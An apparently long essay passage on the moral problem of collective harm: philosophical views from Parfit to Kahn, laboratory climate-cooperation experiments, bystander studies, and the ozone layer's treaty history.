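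Parfit shows why we shouldn't measure each person's contribution as an equal share of the total. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four are already on their way, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If he counts his equal share of the rescue, which is 20 lives, he will join them and the ten will die. He should instead consider what would happen without him, which is that the other four would still save all the miners.

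### A small chance of a large effect

Asking that question seems to bring back the inefficacy problem, but Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that in most real cases it solves it. He writes as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by how good or bad their results are. In his main example a butcher sells chickens from a factory farm and orders another 25 whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on any chicken. But a customer who doesn't know how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of one purchase is

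1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

The size of the butcher's batches doesn't change the average effect of buying a chicken. If the butcher ordered 100 at a time, each purchase would have a 1 in 100 chance of triggering an order for 100 chickens, which averages out to one chicken per purchase. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its eater enjoys the meal, so buying one does more harm than good on average. Estimates of the deaths caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide also average over many emissions in this way.

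The customer whose purchase completes a batch has no special responsibility, because the butcher's order depends only on the day's total. If he sells 67 chickens, he orders two batches, and he would have ordered two if he had sold 66, so no single customer made a difference, including the one who bought the 50th chicken. If he sells exactly 50, any one of the 50 customers could have spared 25 chickens by staying at home. A customer without special information has to assume a 1 in 25 chance that the total is an exact multiple of 25, so the expected effect of a purchase is still one chicken. Kagan accepts that someone who knew for certain that 66 others would buy could buy the 67th with a clear conscience.

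Parfit had already warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high or when people take them many times, as with the components of a nuclear reactor. He also applied the point to voting. At the time there were about 200 million Americans, and some writers put the chance that one vote in a large, closely fought state would decide a presidential election at one in 100 million. On those figures, voting for the better candidate is worthwhile if that candidate's win would benefit the average American more than half as much as voting burdens the voter.

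Mark Budolfson (2018) rejects this defence in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* because real supply chains have slack. Shops throw food away, wholesalers hold spare stock, and a farm may change its output only after a large change in orders. A typical customer's chance of causing the farm to raise more chickens could then be far smaller than we would expect from the average.

How much smaller depends on how predictable demand is. Suppose a farm changes its output in steps of 10,000 chickens, and demand from all other customers follows a bell curve around a fixed average. The table shows the expected number of extra chickens the farm raises because of one purchase.

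| Standard deviation of demand (chickens) | Average demand halfway between two steps | Average demand exactly at a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 4.0 |
| 2,500 | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

In the top row, a customer who knows that demand is halfway between two steps can be almost certain of doing no harm. But at a step, the expected effect of the same purchase is four chickens. A customer who has no idea where demand stands has to average over every possible position, which gives an expected effect of exactly one chicken. So slack alone doesn't excuse the purchase, and Budolfson's argument also requires customers to have good reason to think that demand is steady and far from a step.

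Richard Yetter Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, doubts that they have. Campaigners are persuading people to eat less factory-farmed meat, and someone considering giving it up for moral reasons can't know how many others are about to do the same. He concedes that reasonable people can disagree about this. Alastair Norcross, who had earlier made an argument like Kagan's, adds that even a very different estimate could justify the same behaviour. With the table's figure of 0.43, for example, buying a chicken would still do more harm than good if the bird suffered at least two and a half times as much as the eater enjoyed the meal.

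For emissions, the dispute is partly about timing. If my car trip takes the atmosphere past a harmful threshold, somebody else's trip would have done so a tiny fraction of a second later. Nefsky credits this argument to Budolfson in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, and discusses John Broome's reply that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a minute change in timing could decide where a storm strikes. She answers that the change is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so the chances cancel out. In her view, a single trip makes things worse only if global emissions happen to peak exactly at a threshold, which is very unlikely.

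But even a very short delay is worth something when the damage is large and lasting. Suppose that the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and that passing the threshold costs it a trillion dollars in every later year. Skipping a car trip that emits 10 kilograms postpones the damage by about eight millionths of a second, which is worth about 25 cents. The benefit of many car trips is also small.

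Nefsky has another objection, which doesn't depend on the size of the chance. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, often flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic road most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to hike. One of Lavish's drives could produce the same emissions and the same pleasure as one of Green's. Anyone who judges acts by their expected effects must then condemn both drives or allow both, but most people would criticize only Lavish. Nefsky concludes that the duty must be an imperfect one, like the duty to give to charity, which leaves people some choice about when and how to meet it. A defender of expected effects can reply that Green's drive is as harmful as one of Lavish's, and that Lavish behaves worse because she does such things every week. This reply is consistent,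 but it implies that Green should stay at home.

### Can unnoticeable steps add up to agony?

Appealing to expected effects doesn't help if a single act has no chance of making a difference. That seems to be true of the Harmless Torturers, since by assumption nobody can ever feel one turn of a switch. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. He imagines turning on a thousand switches one at a time and asking a single victim after each whether he is in pain. With no switches on, the victim says no. If every state feels exactly like the one before it, he must still say no after the thousandth switch. But by then he is in agony and says yes. So his answer must change at some switch, and that switch makes a difference he can feel.

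If he is right, the torturers' excuse fails. Suppose each victim passes through 20 noticeably different levels of pain over a thousand turns, and the changes come at different turns for different victims. On average, one turn in 50 raises a victim's pain by a level, so a torturer who turns a thousand switches at once can expect to make about 20 people noticeably worse off, by one level each. That is as many levels as he inflicted on one person in the Bad Old Days.

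Nefsky objects that this argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Most people don't conclude that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being one. "In pain" may be vague in the same way, in which case the victim gets worse over many turns although no particular turn makes him worse. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, summarizes Nefsky's position as the view that the paradox is a problem for everybody and nobody can use it as a proof against one side.

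Chappell (2021), in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, answers that only the words are vague. There may be no exact point at which a fish stock stops being "healthy", but the number of fish is always exact. At some number of fish caught, catching one fewer would have changed how well the stock recovered, even if weather and luck determine that number and nobody could ever discover it. This argument is convincing for fish but less so for pain, because it is not obvious that anything exact underlies how pain feels. The electric current is exact, but Kagan himself says that it matters only through the pain it causes. If pain does vary by exact amounts too small to feel, then Parfit was already right about unnoticeable pain, and the argument about switches is unnecessary.

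Nefsky also considers a version with a thousand torturers and only one victim. Each torturer adds, on average, a fifth of a barely noticeable increase in pain, and gets a pleasant back massage for taking part. Judged by its expected effects, each torturer's act then seems justified. Chappell replies that a tiny increase in pain that lasts for decades could easily outweigh a short massage. And if the thousand massages together are worth more than the victim's suffering, the question becomes whether many small pleasures can ever justify one person's agony, rather than how to judge acts that make no difference. That question troubles anyone who adds up benefits across people.

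### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own answer is clearest in a case about doing good, which she adapts from Parfit. Ten thousand men lie in a desert, intensely thirsty. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water and can pour it into a cart, and the water in the cart will be shared equally among the men. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. Why should anyone give up their pint?

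Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that a pint can help to relieve the men's thirst even if it does not by itself change how any of them feels. In her view, an act can make progress towards a result without determining whether it happens. Roughly, another pint is useful as long as the men might stay thirsty partly because too few people gave water. It stops being useful when the cart is full, a case that Parfit also considered, because it would only make the cart overflow.

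Ordinary speech gives her some support. When a team wins 3–0, we say that each of the three scorers helped to win the match, though the team would still have won if any one of them had not scored. But critics can fairly ask what the help consists of if every man would have felt exactly the same without it. Chappell calls the idea of collective harm without individual difference-making incoherent, or at any rate unmotivated. "Helping" also has no obvious size. Someone who thinks in expected effects can compare the good a pint will do with the owner's own thirst, but someone who knows only that the pint would help can't tell how thirsty the owner must be before the owner may drink it.

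### Complicity and taking part

It may be wrong to take part in a harmful group even if doing so changes nothing. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz held that people take part in a joint project when they intend to do their share of it, and that they are then answerable for what the group does. In one of his examples, as Nefsky recounts it, two friends have a picnic, and one spreads the blanket on a flower bed while the other is fetching drinks from the car. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong but may still owe the gardener an apology.

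This fits the torturers, who work together, but not drivers, who have no common project. The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren therefore dropped the requirement of intention in a 2020 paper. In their view, a person takes part simply by adding to the quantity that causes the harm, such as carbon dioxide in the air, provided that enough other people add to it too.

Nefsky replies with a case in which two starving hikers reach a vending machine. Granola bars are four dollars each, and the machine gives no change. Once it holds eight dollars, a ninth adds to the total but buys nothing. The person who puts it in has taken part, in this sense, in feeding the hikers, but had no reason to do so. Nefsky suspects that taking part seems important only because we tacitly assume that each contribution is useful. A defender could say that the ninth dollar is an obvious waste, while a driver never knows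 whether the total has passed the point at which more emissions stop mattering. But then the driver's reason comes from the chance that their emissions matter, and taking part adds little. Appealing to solidarity doesn't help either, because someone could show solidarity by waving a banner beside the water cart while keeping their pint.

Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, argues that simple complicity would also condemn almost all shopping. Nearly everything in a shop arrived by oil-powered transport, and he says that oil companies routinely commit serious abuses. He proposes instead that the reason not to buy a product grows stronger the more essential harm is to that product. He notes that consumers in Australia and New Zealand buy meat much as Americans do, although farmers there generally treat their animals better. So he blames the worst cruelty mainly on American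 producers and the incentives government policy gives them. A defender of complicity can accept part of this and say that most purchases make us only slightly complicit. Budolfson allows that even slight complicity may give people a weak reason not to buy.

### When someone else would do it anyway

In the cases so far, a single act seems not to matter because its effect is so small. Other acts have large effects but still make no difference, because somebody else would have done the same thing. Venkatesh calls these acts pre-empted and uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, is offered a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks nobody should do such work, but he knows that another chemist will take the job if he refuses. His research might have terrible consequences, but if his replacement would do the same work equally well, George's refusal changes nothing.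 Kagan's calculation doesn't help here, because there is no chance that the outcome depends on George.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because people are often too sure that someone would replace them. The next chemist may work more slowly or also refuse. But the replacement may instead be more enthusiastic about the weapons than George is, so the uncertainty can also favour taking the job.

Cutting car trips or household energy use can be ineffective in both ways, because a household's emissions are tiny and other people's emissions may replace part of what it saves. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, the government issues a fixed number of permits to emit carbon dioxide, and firms buy and sell them. If a household uses less electricity, its supplier needs fewer permits, and another firm can buy the spare ones and emit the same amount. Venkatesh expects the replacement to be only partial, because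 many emissions need no permit and some fossil fuel may stay in the ground for good. He cites Broome's estimate that a pleasure drive in an SUV does one dollar's worth of expected harm. If other people's emissions replaced 60% of what the driver saved by staying at home, the expected harm of the drive would fall to 40 cents.

Clothing factories are a harder case. The political theorist Iris Marion Young described an industry in which every firm works on thin margins under pressure from the firm above it in the supply chain. A factory owner who raised wages would lose orders to a harsher competitor, and workers in the industry as a whole would be no better off.

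Acts that someone else would do anyway need a different remedy from acts with tiny effects. Small cuts in pollution add up, at least where the damage grows steadily. But if ten chemists turn down the same weapons job, they achieve nothing if an eleventh takes it. Only a measure that also binds the replacements will work, such as a ban on the research, a minimum wage for the whole industry or a lower cap on emissions. Individuals can occasionally get round this, as when environmentalists buy emission permits and leave them unused so that no firm can use them.

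### Organizing, and holding back in the meantime

The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, starts from the need for common rules. She defines essentially aggregative harm as a bad outcome of many acts that nobody has deliberately coordinated, when the outcome is worse than the sum of the wrongs attributable to each act. In some of her cases the acts push a total past a threshold, while in others each act is too small to matter morally but a large number of them does matter. She also includes harms that arise when different kinds of acts combine. For example, zoning decisions, landlords' policies, government rules and common attitudes together put many poor single mothers in American cities at risk of losing their homes.

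Such harms lead to diffusion of responsibility, which is also a problem for courts. Elizabeth Kahn proposes two duties to settle who must prevent further harm. The first is to work towards institutions that can prevent the harm reliably, fairly and efficiently. When serious harm is close and such institutions will come too late, people should also avoid acts that contribute to it, wherever holding back could help. Kahn asks which principles would protect people fairly in a world where many will ignore them, so she bases this second duty on Nefsky's idea of helping rather than on Parfit's principles. Parfit's rule for the water cart, for example, applies to people only if they believe that enough others will give, and they may not believe this when many people shirk.

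Organizing has its own inefficacy problem. As Nefsky notes, one more signature on a petition or one more person at a protest rarely changes what a government does. Elizabeth Kahn can answer that her duties rest on what people may fairly ask of one another, whether or not each act changes the result. The stakes are also higher in politics than in private life. If a campaigner has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive for a law that makes ten million people halve their emissions, the expected effect is the same as persuading 100 people to halve theirs. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody can measure such a chance. But a law has the advantage of also binding people who would otherwise emit more as others cut back.

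### What follows for individuals and institutions

The answers lead to different advice.

| Answer | For individuals | For institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticeable harm is real (Parfit) | Hold back even if nobody could feel the difference | Charge for small amounts of damage as well as large ones |
| Small chances count (Kagan) | Hold back when the expected harm is greater than the benefit | Set the charge at the average harm per act |
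| An act can help without deciding the outcome (Nefsky) | Do a reasonable amount over time, with some choice about when | Keep the common goal within reach, so that contributions are not wasted |
| Harm is more essential to some products than to others (Budolfson) | Avoid the products to which it is most essential | Regulate producers before blaming shoppers |
| Others would act anyway (Venkatesh) | Don't count on refusal alone; support rules that bind everyone | Use bans, caps and minimum standards that cover possible replacements |
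| People have a duty to organize (Kahn) | Campaign for common rules, and hold back while they are missing | Create bodies with the power to set and enforce limits |

The disagreement mostly affects advice to individuals. A government that sets a limit for ten million people does not need to know whether one exhaust pipe or one pint of water matters, because the combined effect is clear on all of these views. The inefficacy problem returns when the government is one contributor among nearly two hundred. A small country's government can argue that its emissions make no difference, just as a driver can about one car trip, and if a country taxes a polluting industry, the factories may move abroad.

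## Laboratory experiments: when groups avert a shared loss

Experimenters have tested what people do when one contribution seems too small to matter. Small groups receive real money and face a loss they can avoid only by paying together. In most of these games, the loss represents a climate disaster and the payments represent cuts in emissions.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, designed the game that many later studies adapt. Six students each start with 40 euros. In each of ten rounds they anonymously pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account, and then see what everyone has paid. The group's target for the ten rounds is at least 120 euros, so an equal share is 20 euros each, or 2 euros a round. If the group reaches the target, the students keep the rest of their money. If not, a random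 draw decides whether all six lose everything they have left. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities of loss.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Each player keeps, if all pay 20 euros | Each player keeps on average, if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 euros | 4 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 20 euros | 36 euros | 0 of 10 |

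At a 10% risk, the groups had no good reason to reach the target, since players keep 36 euros on average if they pay nothing and 20 if they reach it. Their failure was therefore not a collective action problem. At 50%, both choices leave players with the same average amount, so only people who dislike risk have a reason to pay. At 90%, reaching the target leaves players with five times as much on average as paying nothing, but half of the groups still failed.

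Reaching a known target is difficult partly because the target doesn't determine who pays. If five players pay 24 euros each, the sixth can pay nothing and keep all 40. The other five keep 16 euros each, which is still four times what they could expect if nobody paid. So each player has a reason to wait for the others to make up the difference, and if too many wait, the group runs out of rounds before reaching the target.

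### Hiding the threshold

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay, but governments do not know how much carbon dioxide would push the climate past a dangerous threshold. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment with 400 students that tested how much this uncertainty matters.

The students played once, in groups of ten. Each had 11 euros and could buy up to 20 poker chips, the first ten for 0.10 euros each and the next ten for 1 euro each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players 0.05 euros, which represented the gradual benefit of lower emissions. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost 15 euros. Each player also had 20 euros that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could lose money overall. Before buying, the players proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips of their own, but neither was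 binding.

The threshold was 150 chips for 20 groups. For the other 20, a computer drew it after the players had bought their chips, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. In half of each set of 20 groups, the players were unsure how large the loss would be.

| | Size of loss known | Size of loss uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | 151 chips on average; 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss | 155 chips; 10 of 10 |
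| Threshold uncertain | 77 chips; 0 of 10 | 80 chips; 0 of 10 |

The payoffs explain most of this. With a threshold of 150, an equal share is 15 chips, ten worth 0.10 euros each and five worth 1 euro each, so it costs a player 6 euros. A player who withholds that share while the others contribute theirs saves 6 euros, but loses 15 euros because the group falls short, and another 0.75 euros because there are 15 fewer chips. Players who expect the others to contribute therefore have no reason to withhold their own share. This makes it a coordination game, and pledges help because players learn from them what to expect of one another.

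When the threshold may lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15/100 = 0.15 euros to the buyer, who also gets the usual 0.05 euros, for a total of 0.20 euros. The chip costs the buyer 1 euro, but it also brings each of the other nine players 0.20 euros, so the group gains 2 euros and the players face a prisoners' dilemma. If all ten players buy 20 chips, each ends up with 10 euros. Any one of them can then save 10 euros by not buying the ten expensive chips, and loses only 2 euros by doing so. If all ten do this, the total drops to 100, the loss is practically certain, and each ends up with nothing from the game.

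A player who followed Kagan's advice and counted the expected effect on everybody would buy the chip. The difference between the two halves of the experiment suggests that most people do not reason that way when the money is their own, even when the ten members of their group have just promised one another to pay.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't change the incentive to pay if the average loss stays the same. At 150 chips, withdrawing one still takes the group from safety to certain loss, and a player who doesn't know how bad the loss will be has to go by the average, which was still 15 euros. Even a loss of 10 euros would outweigh the 6 euros that a cheat saves. The average does matter, as Milinski's three levels of risk show. By contrast, uncertainty about the threshold weakens the incentive because it makes each payment much less likely to be the one that prevents the loss.

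### How much uncertainty cooperation survives

If an uncertain threshold destroys cooperation, better science might restore it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how narrow the range would have to be. Let R be the width of the range, in chips. An extra chip within it lowers the chance of losing 15 euros by 1/R, so its buyer gets back

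0.05 + 15/R euros.

This covers the price of 1 euro only if R is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The economists ran three new versions of the game with 100 students each and compared them with two versions from 2012. The average threshold was 150 in every version.

| Threshold | Buyer's return on an extra 1-euro chip (euros) | Average chips per group | Players who bought at least what they had pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
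|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15.05, if it completes the total | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 1.55 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain; the other six had a chance of 30 to 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0.80 | 117 | 55% | none |
| 135 to 165 | 0.55 | 113 | 46% | none |
| 100 to 200 | 0.20 | 77 | 18% | none for certain; one had a 7% chance |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, where the theory predicted. In the version with a range of 140 to 160, even the best group bought only 139 chips, one too few to have any chance of averting the loss. The players understood what the group needed, since they proposed a group total of 161 chips on average. As the range widened across the five versions, the average pledge rose from about 15 chips to 16, while the average purchase fell from 15 to 8.

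The theory also wrongly predicted that nobody would buy chips once the range was too wide. The groups kept buying, partly because the first ten chips were cheap, but they bought too few. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that moderate uncertainty made no significant difference and that only very wide ranges reduced contributions. Those experiments mostly used groups of five who could not communicate and played every version in turn. The sharp break may therefore appear only where the payoffs and rules reverse the incentive as clearly as they do here.

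The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of 100 euros instead of 15, the permitted range would be 100/0.95, or about 105 chips wide, and cooperation could survive even if the threshold lay anywhere from 100 to 200. So the experiment shows that fear of a loss no longer sustains cooperation when the loss is too small for the width of the range. It does not show that an uncertain threshold always defeats cooperation.

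Applying the model to the climate requires figures that nobody has. Barrett and Dannenberg mention evidence that the polar ice sheets once tipped at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. If crossing the threshold were bad enough, countries would collectively do best to stay below 350. But unless the loss to each country were also large compared with the width of that range, countries acting in their own interest would push the concentration past 550. Research on early warning signs could narrow the range, but the economists doubt that it will do so in time, because some systems may collapse without warning, some warnings are false, and a reliable one may come when little can still be done.

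Barrett argued in an earlier theoretical paper that when countries know the threshold and have enough to lose, a treaty needs no further penalties, because the disaster itself serves as the penalty. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, a working paper on a related experiment, reports that every group that knew the threshold succeeded, which supports this part of the argument. Uncertainty about the threshold was generally harmful, most of all when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Real climate thresholds are closer to that case than to one in which a computer picks the threshold from equally likely numbers.

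### Rich players, pledges and elected representatives

Countries also differ in wealth and in how much they have already emitted. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added these differences to Milinski's game at the 50% risk. For the first three rounds, a computer made the payments. In equal groups, it took 2 euros a round from everyone. In unequal groups, it took 4 euros a round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the poor with 28 euros and the rich with 40 at the start of the fourth round. In half of the groups, players could also twice announce how much they planned to pay.

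| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 reached the target | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups in each version, these differences are weak evidence. If inequality had no effect, a drop from five successes to two, or a larger one, would still happen about one time in six. The pattern within the unequal groups is clearer. In the groups that succeeded, rich players paid an average of 3.17 euros in their first free round, and by the end rich and poor players had each paid about 20 euros. In the groups that failed, rich players paid an average of 2.06 euros in that round, and by the end they had each paid about 13 euros, while poor players had each paid about 18. This doesn't prove that early generosity caused the success, because the rich players chose how much to pay. When asked afterwards whether the rich should pay more, 90% of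 the poor players agreed, but only 62% of the rich players did.

Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2024) report in *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games* that several later experiments found no effect of unequal wealth alone, but that groups were less likely to succeed when the poor also had more to lose. In the standard version of their own experiment, groups that missed the target lost half of their remaining money. In a competitive version, the two richest players lost a tenth of theirs and the two poorest lost nine tenths. Twelve of 24 groups reached the target in the competitive version, compared with 18 of 24 in the standard one, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

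Pledges helped most where players already had something to gain by keeping them. Tavoni's players knew the threshold, and on average they contributed almost exactly what they had pledged. When Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew only that the threshold was somewhere from 100 to 200, fewer than one in five contributed what they had pledged. This is a reason to doubt the Paris agreement, which relies on voluntary national pledges.

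Governments negotiate on behalf of voters, and voters may not want a negotiator who pays a fair share. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues divided groups of 18 students into six "countries" of three. One student in each country decided how much of its 120 euros to pay, while the other two watched. Each group played three games of ten rounds, with a 90% risk of loss if it paid too little in total.

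In the first game, 5 of 15 groups of representatives reached the target, compared with 9 of 15 groups in which six students played for themselves. The experimenters had picked the first representatives at random, so the difference cannot come from the kind of person who seeks office. People seem to bargain harder when they act for others. The countries then held elections, and the representatives they re-elected had paid less, on average, than those they voted out. Most of the selfish representatives who won re-election kept paying less than their share.

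Even so, groups succeeded more often with each successive game. Across all versions of the experiment, including one in which 18 students each played for themselves, 40% reached the target in the first game, 56% in the second and 67% in the third. Players who had paid at least a fair share increased their payments, while the others hardly changed theirs. Milinski and colleagues call the low payers extortioners because they leave the rest to choose between covering the shortfall and losing everything. Covering it is usually the better choice, so the low payers earn more. In the groups of 18 individual players, however, the shortfall was often too large for the others to cover.

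The most recent of these experiments tested whether people pay more once the damage has started. Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, had 540 British students play in 90 groups of six, with 40 pounds each and the same 90% risk. A third of the groups played the usual game. The other groups also had to keep up with a payment schedule, and every member was fined if the group was behind after the second, fourth, sixth or eighth round. The fine was always 1 pound in one version and rose from 1 pound to 4, 8 and finally 16 in another.

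Keeping to the schedule cost nothing extra, since the payments counted towards the final target. Yet only 9 of 30 groups with the constant fine and 12 of 30 with the rising fine avoided every fine. Groups with fines reached the final target about as often as groups without them. Payments rose shortly before a deadline and fell afterwards. About 35% of the players paid less than 20 pounds in total, and this share was similar with and without fines. A player's first-round payment predicted their total payment fairly well.

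The rising fine is hard to interpret because it also took away money that players could have paid in, and some groups lost so much that they could no longer reach the target. Lost money does not explain why the constant fine also failed to raise the success rate, since it cost a player at most 4 pounds. But Milinski and Innocenti go too far when they suggest that extortioners are enforcing climate change. They call everyone who paid less than 20 pounds an extortioner, including a player who paid 18, and we cannot tell from low payments whether someone meant to exploit the others or merely expected the group to fail.

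### When one helper is enough

In many emergencies one person can prevent the harm, but everyone present may leave it to someone else. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané began to study this after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had watched and done nothing, but later research found that this was greatly exaggerated.

Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) describes an experiment in which students sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. They heard another student, actually a recording, begin to stammer, say he was having a seizure and ask for help. The last column of the table gives the calculated chance that at least one person would help if there really were that many listeners, each acting independently.

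| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students who went for help before the seizure ended | Chance that the victim gets help from at least one listener |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| One | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 84% |

A student who believed that four others were listening was much less likely to help, which is the classic evidence for diffusion of responsibility. But the victim's chance of getting help hardly changes with group size, because more potential helpers make up for each one's reluctance. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned about the victim. Their hands trembled, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

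That calculation fails when people can watch one another. In a second experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported it. If three such people acted independently, at least one would report it 98% of the time, but someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three. Each student apparently took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. So people in a group may fail to act because they misjudge the danger, as well as because they leave the response to someone else.

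In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues found more hopeful results in street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander stepped in to calm, separate or comfort people in 91% of the conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present. These results are consistent with the intercom experiment. In a crowd of 16 people who act independently, each needs only a 14% chance of stepping in for the victim to have a 91% chance of help. A street fight is also harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke from a vent is.

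Large numbers of people give no such protection against accumulative harm, because adding people adds emitters as well as helpers. If the share of people willing to cut their emissions falls from 85% to 31%, 1,000 people make 310 contributions instead of 850.

### From students to governments

A laboratory game can isolate one cause. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only what players knew about the threshold, so the gap between 18 successes in 20 and none in 20, which is far too large to be chance, must come from that change. The success rates themselves don't show how likely governments are to succeed. At a 90% risk, with six students playing for themselves, half of the groups succeeded in 2008 and three fifths in the first game in 2016.

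Mokos and colleagues tested a common objection, that students are generous with money they have just been given. They had some players earn the money first by counting zeros in rows of digits. Those groups reached the target in 18 of 24 cases, against 12 of 24 for groups with free money. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people refuse to contribute money they have earned.

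The small number of equal players is a more serious limitation. If five of the ten players in the chip game formed a bloc and shared their winnings, an extra chip within the range of 100 to 200 would earn the bloc 5 × 0.20 = 1 euro, exactly what it costs, and a bloc of six would gain by buying it. A few large countries that suffer much of the damage may therefore have reasons to act that no student had. On the other hand, students pay and lose their own money within an hour or so. A government that cuts emissions imposes costs on today's voters to prevent losses that will fall largely on other people, decades later, which weakens the fear that cooperation in these games depends on.

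Mokos and colleagues list further differences, such as the exact target, the fixed deadline and the small groups, and conclude that most of them make the laboratory problem easier than the real one. The exceptions are that governments have reputations to protect and can negotiate at length. Unlike the students, governments can also change the rules, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay outside a treaty.

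## The ozone layer: how a treaty stopped a shared harm

In the 1980s governments faced the same kind of problem as the students in these experiments, and they solved it by changing the rules. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, were thinning the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more sunburn and skin cancer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production of CFCs and related chemicals. Every country has since joined, and they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

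### What one spray can does

CFCs seemed ideal because they do not burn, poison people or react with much else. But this also means that they drift around the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains what happens when they reach the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

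Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process. It can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

A spray can with 200 grams of CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, contains enough chlorine to destroy roughly 16 tonnes of ozone. But the ozone layer holds about three billion tonnes, so this is only about five billionths of the total. The loss is also spread over many decades, while sunlight keeps making new ozone. Nobody could notice the effect of one can. Unlike Parfit's Harmless Torturers, people who used spray cans did not know who their victims would be, and someone who developed skin cancer 30 years later could not trace it to a particular can or even to CFCs.

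### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this explanation in the journal *Nature* in 1974. They argued from the chemistry that the CFCs already in the air would destroy ozone, but they had not observed any loss. Manufacturers replied that governments should not regulate based on an unproven theory.

Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. The European Community did less, capping production capacity and cutting use in sprays by 30%. World production fell for a few years, but these measures did not stop manufacturers from using more CFCs in refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronics, and production rose again.

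In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but required no cuts. Two months later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Satellites showed that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent. According to NASA, the lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

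Existing models had predicted a gradual loss of a few per cent. They left out reactions on clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. These reactions make chlorine far more destructive there, so although emissions built up gradually, the damage over Antarctica accelerated in a way nobody had predicted. The hole made the public more anxious, but the negotiators did not formally rely on it, because scientists had not yet proved what caused it. They concluded the treaty on 16 September 1987. Results from research flights, released two weeks later, tied the hole to chlorine.

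### Limits that members could tighten

The treaty limits what each country produces and consumes, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A government can therefore check a few factories and its ports instead of millions of spray cans and refrigerators. The original timetable required developed countries to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level in 1989, then cut them by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998.

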